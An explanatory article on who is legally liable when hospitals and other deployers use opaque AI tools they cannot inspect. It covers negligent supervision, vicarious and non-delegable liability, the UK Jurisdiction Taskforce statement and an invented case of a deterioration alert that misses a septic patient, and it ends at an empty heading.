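# Legal responsibility for AI systems that deployers supervise but cannot inspect

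## Deployers, developers and what each can see

Legal responsibility for an AI system means being liable, usually to pay compensation, when the system contributes to someone's harm. It is hardest to assign when the organisation using the system did not build it. Hospitals, employers and landlords license AI tools from other firms and use them on patients, job applicants and tenants. Courts and regulators expect these organisations to supervise the tools, but the tools are often opaque systems, meaning that the organisation can see only the output and cannot find out the reasons for it.

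Lawyers apply doctrines much older than AI to this problem. Under negligent supervision, a firm is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, watching or restraining the people or tools that act for it. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not careless. Under the learned intermediary rule, an American doctrine, a maker of drugs or medical devices meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, and need not warn the patient. The European Union has added legislation written for AI, chiefly the AI Act of 2024.

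Regulators usually assume that the people they hold responsible know the risks of their activity and can control them, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. The deployer of an opaque system has a good deal of control over those risks but knows rather little about them. Whether making deployers pay for harm leads to safer use or only to more paperwork depends heavily on what they can see.

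### From the developer to the patient

The chain begins with the developer, the firm that trains the AI model. A vendor turns the model into a finished product and sells or licenses it; sometimes one firm does both. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product to work in its own activity, for instance a hospital. An employee, say a nurse, reads what the product puts out and acts on it or doesn't. Last comes the person whom the result affects. (Writers differ on the words. Reed and colleagues call the vendor a "deployer" and the hospital a "user". In the AI Act the hospital is the deployer, and the word has that sense below.)

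| Party | What it controls | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's design, tests before release | How, and on whom, customers will use the model |
| Vendor | The finished product, its updates, its documents, the licence terms | How well the product works on one hospital's patients |
| Deployer (hospital) | Whether to buy, on which wards, at what alert threshold, with how many staff | Weaknesses that firms further up the chain have found |
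| Employee (nurse) | Whether to follow the tool or go and look at the patient | How the tool reached its output |
| Person harmed (patient) | Nothing about the tool | Sometimes, that a tool was in use at all |

No one in that chain has complete information. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may never learn of a risk that arises upstream. Firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only from how components interact. For example, a model may expect current blood pressures on a ward where nurses enter them an hour late.

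Many hospitals are already in this position. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Of these, 74% had models from the firm that supplies their electronic records, and 55% reported models of their own, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that these are mostly adaptations of commercial ones.

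### Why a deployer cannot look inside

A deployer may be unable to inspect a system because the vendor keeps it secret, because nobody can fully explain the model, or because the deployer lacks the staff or the contractual right to look. The researcher Jenna Burrell drew a similar distinction in 2016. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates her forms of opacity as deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and the opacity of machine learning at scale. She separated them because she thought each needed its own remedy.

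Deployers sometimes cannot inspect a system because its developer keeps it secret. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, sells a "deterioration index" that estimates which patients are getting worse. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) were able to report that the index updates every 15 minutes and that Epic trained it to predict death, transfer to intensive care and resuscitation, but Epic had not published its structure, parameters or training procedure. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity and argue that it is harder to overcome than ordinary industrial secrecy. A competitor can buy a rival's engine and take it apart, but a decision system's results are spread across thousands of people, and often only the organisation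 using it can put them together. Some terms of use also forbid reverse engineering, and they give ChatGPT as an example.

Some models are opaque even to their developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A large model spreads what it has learned over billions or trillions of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Techniques for studying these internals need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The system's own written reasons do not help much either. Reed and colleagues caution that a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, and that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

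That account fits general-purpose models such as chatbots. The model behind a hospital ward's warning score may be far simpler, perhaps simple enough for a statistician to follow line by line. As long as the vendor keeps the design secret, the hospital cannot tell whether its model is simple or complex, so it has to take on trust any claim that nobody can explain it.

Deployers' own limits are a separate obstacle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes from Burrell the point that opacity depends on the viewer as well as the system. Even competent people may fail to understand a system that is understandable in principle, because it has too many weights to work through. Many hospitals also skip checks that need no inside access. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US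 hospitals with machine learning models in these systems in 2024 had checked the accuracy of all or most of them, 56.9% had checked for bias, and 58.1% evaluated and monitored them after launch. Checking accuracy takes only the tool's outputs and the hospital's own records, so something other than secrecy held the rest back, most likely a lack of staff or money, or other priorities.

A legislature could address secrecy fairly directly by ordering the vendor to open its files to the hospital or to an outside examiner bound to confidentiality. It could also void licence terms that forbid testing. A shortage of competent staff is harder to fix, because requiring hospitals to have qualified people does not increase the number available, and a small rural hospital would probably have to share an examiner with others. Legislation also cannot make a model explicable when its developer cannot explain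 it.

A law could still influence which model the hospital gets. Cofone and Strandburg argue that whoever chooses the algorithm controls how opaque it is, and that choosing an explainable one often reduces performance only slightly. They add that facts about a system's objectives and training data are useful even when its workings can't be explained.

Evidence from hospital wards partly supports them. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, a published formula from the Royal College of Physicians that staff can work out without a computer, did better than Epic's closed index. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of 8 hours' warning, against 1 hour for Epic's. But the best performer was eCART, a closed machine-learning model that the researchers had developed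 themselves. On these figures, a hospital that insisted on a readable score would lose nothing by replacing Epic's index with NEWS, but might do worse than one that used eCART.

### What the hospital can still see

A hospital that cannot inspect a system's internals still has the inputs, which come from its own records, as well as every score and alert, the vendor's documents, and data on which patients went on to intensive care and which died. That is enough for black-box testing, or checking a system only by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs. The hospital will usually lack the weights, the training data, the model's full reasoning and any record of failures at other hospitals. The developer has much of this information. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests,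 but disclose little of this.

The vendor's documents are a poor substitute for the hospital's own results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who will have the event above one who will not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the deterioration index, Epic's figures came to 0.80 and the outside studies to 0.79. For the sepsis model, Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the outside studies came to 0.65.

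Averages also hide considerable variation between hospitals. In one study of seven hospitals, the deterioration index scored from 0.72 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to run such a tool at first without showing staff the scores, and to compare its predictions with what happened to patients.

A hospital can bargain for more information and control. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) lists terms worth asking for: notice of material changes, version histories, audit logs, evidence of how the tool performs on subgroups of patients, audits by independent reviewers, and a right to pause the tool or switch it off. None of these requires the vendor to hand over its source code. They reduce some of the vendor's secrecy but do not help with a model that no one can explain. Deeper access may or may not help a hospital catch more errors; that is an empirical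 question.

### A patient the tool did not flag

This case is invented, but each part of it is ordinary. A hospital licenses a closed tool that scores every inpatient's risk of sudden decline every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the score passes a threshold. The vendor built the tool on a separate developer's model. The licence forbids reverse engineering and gives the hospital no access to the internals. Before launch, the hospital runs the tool silently for two months and finds an overall accuracy close to the vendor's figure, but it does not check accuracy separately for patients recovering from surgery. To reduce false alarms for nurses, it picks the higher of the vendor's two suggested thresholds.

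One night a patient two days out from bowel surgery has a slightly fast pulse and tells the nurse that he feels unwell. The tool shows no alert. The nurse, who has seven other patients, takes this to mean he can wait. Four hours later the patient is in septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. He survives with permanent kidney damage. Nobody at the hospital can work out why his score stayed low, and the vendor refers the hospital to its documentation.

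*Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* (2026), on systems that monitor hospital infections, calls this hazard "false reassurance", in which clinicians stop using their own judgement because no alert came. The arithmetic shows why the nurse's inference was more reasonable than it looks. Patel and colleagues tabulate results for Epic's index at two thresholds from the study by Edelson and colleagues. At the lower threshold, the index caught 50% of deteriorations and correctly gave no alert in 91% of the other cases. At the higher one, it caught 24% and correctly gave no alert in 98%.

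Of every 1,000 cases, 12 would end in deterioration, at roughly the rate those results imply. At the higher threshold, the tool would flag 3 of the 12 and miss 9, or three-quarters of the patients it is meant to find. It would also raise about 20 false alarms, leaving 968 safe cases without an alert. When the tool raised no alert, it would therefore be right in 968 of 977 cases, or 99% of the time. But 988 of the 1,000 cases were safe to begin with, so the absence of an alert would give the nurse almost no new information. The lower threshold would catch 6 of the 12 but raise about 90 false alarms. The hospital chose between these thresholds, and it could understand that choice without seeing the model's internals.

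### The terms of liability law

Legal liability is only one part of what people mean by responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) separates it from the clinician's professional responsibility, the hospital's internal governance and the vendor's obligations, though writers often treat the four as one. If the patient sues, the defendants will be people and firms, not the tool. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that liability affects a model only indirectly, through the choices of the deployer or vendor that has to pay.

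The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient has to prove four things. The first is *duty*, meaning that the defendant owed him care. A hospital plainly owes this duty to its inpatients, but whether a developer two contracts away does is open to argument. The second is *breach*, meaning conduct that fell short of reasonable care. He could point to the missing check on surgical patients, the high threshold, and the nurse's decision to let him wait.

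*Causation* means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Here the patient must show that a careful hospital would have noticed his decline sooner and that earlier treatment would have saved his kidneys. Opacity makes the first harder to prove, because if nobody knows why the score stayed low, it is difficult to show that a better test before launch would have exposed the weakness. The last element is *damages*, the money that compensates him for losses such as the cost of treatment, lost earnings and pain.

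The claimant can sue the hospital for its own negligence or on the basis of vicarious liability, which means answering for another person's wrong without being at fault oneself. The second claim depends on the nurse. *The law code of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that it fails without proven malpractice by a member of staff.

*Strict liability* is liability without proof of carelessness. It is best known from claims against makers of defective products, where the injured person must show a defect and the harm it caused. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) favours a strict approach for medical AI, with the burden spread over more parties. A patient would still have to show a defect in a product whose workings the vendor does not disclose.

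*Apportionment* is the division of damages among several responsible parties. If a court sets damages at $1 million and assigns 60% to the hospital, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the developer, some US states require each defendant to pay only its own share. In others, the patient may collect the full sum from any one defendant, which must then seek the others' shares from them and bears the loss if one is bankrupt.

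An *indemnity*, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, can undo the court's division. The hospital in the example promised to indemnify the vendor against patients' claims, so it must cover the vendor's $300,000 and pays $900,000 in total. It also agreed to a clause that caps what it can recover from the vendor at one year's licence fees. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms put any use of ChatGPT's outputs at the user's sole risk and include an indemnity in OpenAI's favour. Such terms do not reduce what the hospital owes the patient, because contracts do not displace legal duties, as *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) reminds clinicians.

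## Negligent supervision: what care a deployer can be asked to take

The patient in the example can sue the hospital over its own conduct, whether or not the nurse did anything wrong. One such claim is negligent supervision.

American courts based the rule on what the employer knew. In *Brown Ex Rel. Brown v. Argenbright Security, Inc* (2001), a case before the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, a security guard at a Safeway supermarket had searched a twelve-year-old girl for stolen candy and, by her account, touched her sexually. The court let a jury decide whether the guard's employer, the contractor Argenbright, was liable for his conduct under respondeat superior, because he might have been acting partly for its benefit. Safeway won on negligent supervision. That claim required proof that the firm "knew or should have known" of dangerous or incompetent behaviour and then failed to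 supervise adequately, and no one with power over the guard had seen the search in time to stop it. The judges added that such a claim can succeed even if the person under supervision is not the firm's employee.

Several related claims could arise from the night on the ward. Negligent selection concerns the choice of tool, for instance if the hospital bought it without reading outside studies that found it much less accurate than the vendor claimed. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person unfit to use it, whether or not that person is an employee. Letting a temporary nurse use the tool without training on its alerts might be an example. Negligent supervision concerns what the hospital did or didn't do once the tool was running. Vicarious liability, by contrast, depends on a wrong by the nurse.

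The distinction affects what evidence the jury hears. Most American courts dismiss claims about an employer's own negligence once the employer admits vicarious liability, reasoning that those claims add nothing to the damages. A hospital could therefore admit that the nurse was careless and keep its choice of threshold from the jury. In Colorado, the patient can avoid this by not asserting vicarious liability. In *Brown v. Long Romero* (2021), the Colorado Supreme Court reinstated a negligent hiring claim against a birth centre because the parents had not asserted vicarious liability.

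### Supervising a nurse and supervising a tool

The traditional rule concerns human employees. Under a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential 1958 summary of American law, anyone who runs an enterprise should guard against the "human traits" of employees. Judge Nebeker quoted the comment in a dissent in *Murphy v. Army Distaff Foundation, Inc.*, a case about a gardener who had shot someone on his employer's grounds. Unlike an employee, a warning score has no temper and cannot be disciplined.

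The Restatement's wording is broader than that comment. Section 213, which the judges in the Safeway case quoted, covers carelessness in using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work and carelessness "in the supervision of the activity". A deterioration tool is an instrumentality, and inpatient care is an activity. The illustrations Nebeker listed also fit quite well: a railway without adequate rules for trains running in opposite directions, a busy garage whose entrance crosses a sidewalk, and a gunpowder maker that did not regulate the disposal of its waste. In each, the firm was at fault for not setting a rule for a dangerous operation, much as a hospital might fail to tell nurses what the absence of an alert means.

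Some states give patients a more direct claim against hospitals. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital can be liable to patients for its own negligence, separately from that of its staff. The National Law Review lists the hospital's four duties: to keep facilities and equipment safe and adequate, to select and retain competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies. An alert tool is probably best classed as equipment, and the threshold and the instructions to nurses are rules. The duty to oversee practitioners doesn't fit the tool well unless a court decides that software practises medicine. A patient doesn't need that duty, though, because they can treat the tool as equipment and still question how the hospital chose, tested and monitored it.

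### Weighing a precaution against the harm

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sunk, and the dispute was partly about whether its owner should have kept an attendant on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Care is due when B < P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, lawyers and economists now usually apply the test at the margin. If a precaution lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, omitting it is negligent when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

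A hospital can take at least six precautions without seeing inside the tool.

| Precaution | What the hospital would do | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Compare outside results with those of a published score such as NEWS | Staff time, perhaps a higher price |
| Testing on local cases | Run it silently and check accuracy by type of patient | An analyst's time, a later launch |
| Limiting its use | Keep it off wards that the test did not cover | Those wards go without any benefit |
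| Monitoring | Compare alerts with outcomes each month and log complaints | Continuing staff time |
| Overriding | Let nurses call a doctor whatever the score | Some needless calls |
| Shutting it down | Return to manual scoring if results fall below a set level | Loss of any benefit, and keeping staff in practice |

The alert threshold shows how the formula works. Moving to the lower threshold would catch three more deteriorations in every 1,000 cases but cause about 70 more false alarms. Suppose that a nurse spends ten minutes on each extra false alarm and costs $60 an hour. Then B is $700. Suppose also that one early warning in 50 prevents a permanent injury worth $500,000. The three extra warnings would then avoid an expected loss of 3 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $30,000, which is far more than B. The lower threshold would cost less than the harm it avoids unless fewer than about one warning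 in 2,100 prevented such an injury.

The money figures are invented, and counting only nurses' time understates the burden. False alarms also take nurses away from other patients, and staff who hear too many may stop responding. The hospital could defend its threshold on those grounds, but its defense would be much stronger if it had measured how its nurses respond to alarms.

The missing check on surgical patients looks worse for the hospital. Splitting the results of the silent run by type of patient might take an analyst two weeks and cost, say, $8,000. If there was a one-in-ten chance of finding a weakness, and fixing it would have prevented one $500,000 injury every two years, the check had an expected value of $25,000 in its first year.

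Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doubts that the economic model is much use for an opaque system, because nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk in the individual case without the underlying data, the design and the calibration. She is right about the individual patient, whose score nobody on the ward can explain. But a hospital sets its thresholds and tests for thousands of patients at a time, and its own records can supply the rates it needs to do that. Her objection is stronger where the records are thin, as with rare conditions, small groups of patients or a model that the vendor updated last week.

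### The English account of careless use

Few courts have decided negligence claims over AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how the private law of England and Wales would treat unintended harm from AI. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology, pointing to unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control, and sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot deal with it.

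A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives a fairly concrete list of ways professionals can use AI carelessly, including using an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence (particularly on a new system or an untested provider), failing to test or validate outputs, and failing to oversee them. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that hospitals should train staff before a tool goes live. The taskforce's draft also had an example similar to the unchecked surgical patients. According to Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), the example was that a company that skips real-world testing of a factory robot would probably be negligent if the robot failed to recognise a wheelchair user and hurt them.

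The taskforce also expects a professional to have a "sufficient understanding" of the system. A workable reading is that the user must know what the tool is for, how often it is wrong, and which kinds of patients it has not been tested on. If the phrase also required knowing why a particular output appeared, no hospital could use an opaque tool with reasonable care, and many existing tools would be unlawful.

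The taskforce is more cautious about whether the companies that make AI systems owe the patient a duty. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a narrow application, such as software that reads scans, may owe one if it knew or should have known that errors were likely to exist, be hard for radiologists to spot, and cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the one at issue was foreseeable.

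That argument protects developers less than it may seem to. A developer that markets its model to hospitals can hardly call hospital use unforeseeable, and Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce leaves room for a duty where foreseeable harm follows from foreseeable use. For the hospital in the example, the vendor is therefore a more promising co-defendant than the developer of the underlying model.

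The taskforce adds that an application developer that releases updates to fix risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman says this could create a perverse incentive, since a developer could avoid the duty by leaving faults alone, but thinks other pressures outweigh it. Leaving a known fault in place makes harm more likely, and if a court finds a duty anyway, the failure to update could itself be the breach.

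### A weakness that testing would miss

Suppose the tool fails for one patient in 10,000, through some rare combination of drugs and late blood-pressure readings. The hospital's silent test of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including even one such failure. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need to test about 30,000 patients. At the same rate, that would take 20 months, and no patient would benefit from the tool during that time.

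The Hand formula does not require a deployer to withdraw a useful tool because it will sometimes fail, and English law probably doesn't either. Berz compares the problem with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road. The club was not liable, because the risk was small enough for a reasonable club to go on playing. On the same reasoning, a hospital with sensible safeguards may keep using such a tool.

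However, if 100 hospitals of the same size use the tool, they will see about 180 such failures a year between them. Berz points out that a claimant can use population-wide data to show that what looked like a one-off failure was part of a series. The vendor is much better placed than any hospital to notice the series. So a court could reasonably ask the hospital whether it had sought a right to be told about failures elsewhere, which takes little effort, and ask the vendor what it knew and when.

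A patient in England may not have to prove that the hospital was careless. Hospitals there owe patients a non-delegable duty, which means they remain bound by it even when they hire someone else to perform it. A&O Shearman reads the taskforce as saying that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a tool it bought even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

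### A weakness the hospital knew about

If nurses on the surgical ward had instead complained three times that the tool stayed silent while their patients got worse, and nobody had acted, the case would be close to the core of negligent supervision. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) summarises a case in which an off-duty police officer shot his girlfriend at home. The court let a claim against the city go forward because the city had allegedly had notice of his violent tendencies. The shooting was well outside his work, but that did not defeat a claim about the city's own failure to act on what it knew.

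Responding would be a small burden, because the hospital could tell surgical nurses not to rely on the absence of an alert, or return that ward to manual scores, while it waited for the vendor. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues on economic grounds that users who understand a tool's error rate should be responsible for relying on it, and that their responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. On that view, a hospital that cannot inspect the tool is excused from knowing why it fails, but must still act once it knows about the failures.

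The hospital might still argue that its nurses' knowledge should not be attributed to it. Safeway won partly because an employee who may have been present had no power over the guard and no chance to alert anyone who had it. A hospital with no channel for complaints could try the same defence, though in Pennsylvania the lack of a channel would itself look like a breach of the duty to adopt adequate rules.

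A rule that bases liability on knowledge also gives hospitals some reason not to look for problems. The words "should have known" remove part of that reason, because a hospital that skips a cheap test is liable for what the test would have shown. English judges can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have gathered it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court treated the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's with scepticism. Berz thinks courts could do the same to a hospital that kept no record of a tool's outputs or of how staff weighed them. She adds that the inference depends on a duty to keep the record, so a hospital that never had to log the scores would be at less risk.

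### Overruling a tool that beats the doctors

Now suppose the tool does raise an alert. A doctor examines the patient, disagrees with the alert and lets him go back to sleep, but the tool was right. Studies show that it is more accurate than the average doctor at this task. Was the doctor negligent?

Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that opinion stands up to logic (*Bolitho*, 1997). Berz argues that a tool's statistical superiority does not by itself set the standard under either case. Negligence depends on what it was reasonable for this particular doctor to do, given what she could grasp at the time. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this one, and it may do worse on the kind of patient being treated. The claimant would have to show that the tool's advantage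 was decisive for that doctor and that patient, which is rarely possible.

If an AI tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor does so 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The tool will be right in 69% of those disagreements and the doctor in 31%. A doctor who always overrode the tool would do worse than one who always followed it, but nearly a third of her overrides would be correct, and none of those would reach a court. A judge who sees only the overrides that ended badly will find it hard to tell a poor habit from bad luck. Real disagreements are also not random, because the doctor may have noticed something that never entered the record.

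In Berz's scheme, a doctor has a duty to follow a device's recommendation only if several conditions hold. Use of the device must be lawful and suit the patient. A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it, or the profession must have adopted it as ordinary practice. The doctor must also be able to find out, in clinical terms, why the device made the recommendation. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation must justify this with evidence, such as a mismatch between the training data and the patient, and cannot rely on unease alone.

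The requirement of an explanation is the most disputable. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Berz answers that drug trials meet clear standards of safety and efficacy, and that testing of AI tools currently does not. That justifies demanding better trials more than it justifies demanding explanations, since techniques for explaining a model's outputs can mislead. If a closed tool had passed trials of the same quality on patients like this one, it would be hard to defend a doctor who ignored it without a reason, even if she could not see how it worked.

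The taskforce goes some way in that direction, suggesting that a professional can be negligent for *not* using AI. It gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Clyde & Co explains that the question would still be whether a responsible and logical body of opinion supported that choice. A&O Shearman infers from the example that liability is likely only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome.

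Following the tool can be negligent too. Berz would generally treat reliance on an endorsed system as reasonable, except that a doctor may be at fault if she used it outside its intended scope, used it on a group of patients for whom nobody had validated it, or followed it when other clinical signs contradicted it. Where the stakes are grave and the output comes with no discernible reason, she may have to check it by conventional means. The nurse's reliance on the tool in the example looks doubtful because her patient said he felt unwell and his pulse was slightly fast. If the hospital had taught her that no alert meant no danger, much of the fault would be the hospital's.

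If a clinician reasonably relied on output that was wrong, a claim against the clinician fails. Clyde & Co notes that the patient must then consider suing the firms that developed or supplied the tool.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the error

Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, which gives deployers and developers a general defence. They can argue that if nobody, including the people who trained the model, could have predicted an error, nobody was careless in failing to prevent it. The taskforce itself treats an unpredictable relation between inputs and outputs as a characteristic of AI, and it accepts part of this argument. Mandagere reports its view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict.

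The reply is that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not its exact course. Berz applies this to kinds of error, so that a wrong diagnosis is foreseeable even if its precise mechanism is not. The taskforce similarly considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as Pinsent Masons quotes in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The taskforce also compares AI with a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually release the adult whose carelessness set events in motion.

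The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of failure. Described broadly, the tool fails to flag patients who are getting worse, which the hospital could have learned from published results showing that it misses three-quarters of them at the higher threshold. A narrower description, that the tool gives a low score when a particular drug is combined with a late blood-pressure reading, covers something nobody had thought of. The broad description seems right for judging the hospital, because precautions such as regular rounds, manual scores and a nurse free to call a doctor guard against missed patients whatever the cause.

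But if the general risk of error were enough for liability, every error would be negligent and liability would in effect be strict. Foreseeing that some patients will be missed does not establish which test would have caught this patient's condition, so he still has to name a precaution that a reasonable hospital would have taken and show that it would probably have saved his kidneys.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes easing that burden for general-purpose models by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under this doctrine, a claimant can sometimes rely on the fact that a product failed in a way that sound products ordinarily don't, without identifying the defect. The doctrine would help most against a chatbot that told a nurse to give ten times the right dose. It would help less with a warning score, because even a sound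 score misses some patients, so a single miss is poor evidence of a defect.

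## Respondeat superior: whether a firm answers for its AI as for an employee

The patient in the example would have an easier claim if a technician had been watching the ward's readings that night instead of software and had carelessly overlooked his. Under respondeat superior, he would have to prove the technician's carelessness but not the hospital's. Because software was watching, he must show that the hospital itself, the nurse or a firm further up the chain was at fault. Several scholars want to close this gap by treating some AI systems as if they were employees.

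### What the rule requires

Under respondeat superior, as the American Law Institute set it out in section 7.07 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a firm is liable when its employee commits a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence, within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. A firm is not usually liable in this way for an independent contractor, such as an outside plumber who decides how to do the job.

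One justification for the rule is control. An employer can train, instruct and dismiss its staff, and will probably take more care in doing so if it has to pay for their mistakes. The law professor Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, pairs control with benefit, since the firm also gains from what its employees do. Another justification is loss spreading. A hospital with insurance and thousands of patients can absorb the cost of a $500,000 injury far more easily than a nurse or a patient.

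Another argument for respondeat superior is that an enterprise should pay for the risks it creates. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the drydock where it lay, and part of the dock sank. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit still held the government liable, reasoning that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities.

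Loss spreading and enterprise risk apply about as well to a hospital's software as to its staff. Control is harder to carry over.

### Why nobody is vicariously liable for a tool

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law does not allow vicarious liability for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable. An employer remains vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses the system, and Whittaker adds that the analysis is the same as for any other staff mistake.

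It is settled for now that AI is not a legal person. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain that the law treats an AI system as property, much as it treats animals. For example, a person hurt by a dog sues its owner.

The other premise is too strong as stated. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man had carelessly injured his wife while working. New York law at the time did not let a wife sue her husband for negligence, but the state's highest court let her sue his employer. An employer can therefore be liable for an employee whom the victim could not have sued. The husband had still behaved carelessly, though, and the claim fails because software cannot be careless in the legal sense, since it owes nobody a duty.

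Lawmakers could make a firm answer for its AI even though the AI lacks legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang recall that Roman law denied slaves legal personality, yet Roman lawyers created special legal actions to hold masters liable for their slaves' business dealings. A master was fully liable if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had let the slave manage.

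American law starts from a similar position. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, that the drafters cited only one article in support, and that scholars have argued both sides. If a program is an instrumentality, the patient's claim again depends on whether the hospital used it carelessly.

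### Duties a hospital cannot hand over

Some claimants can avoid the obstacle by relying on the non-delegable duty that an NHS trust owes its patients. The taskforce says this duty applies when a diagnostic tool the trust bought is defective, and Mandagere explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust took on. The tool's legal status doesn't matter because the trust has broken its own duty.

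Few organisations owe non-delegable duties. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, trace the defining features of these duties to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A girl had suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, and the UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Prisons and care homes can owe one too. A rejected job applicant, who was never in the firm's care, would have trouble relying on such a duty.

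*Woodland* also leaves open whether a trust is liable for a defective AI tool when the developer was not negligent. In Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's summary, the organisation answers for the *negligence* of the contractor it outsourced the work to. If courts keep that requirement, patients will have to prove that the developer was careless in building a product whose design they cannot see. If a defect is enough, the trust has something close to strict liability for its software. The taskforce's example is compatible with either reading.

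In the running example, an English patient might not succeed under either reading. A tool is not obviously defective if it misses about as many deteriorations as one would expect from published results. The hospital's own choices were harder to defend than the tool.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that a trust's contract may prevent or limit its claim against the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A cap on recovery like the one in the example could leave the trust with most of the bill.

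Section 7.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* contains a comparable American rule. Someone legally required to protect another cannot avoid liability by delegating the task, "whether or not the delegate is an agent". States differ on when a hospital owes its patients such a duty.

### The case for treating AI as an employee

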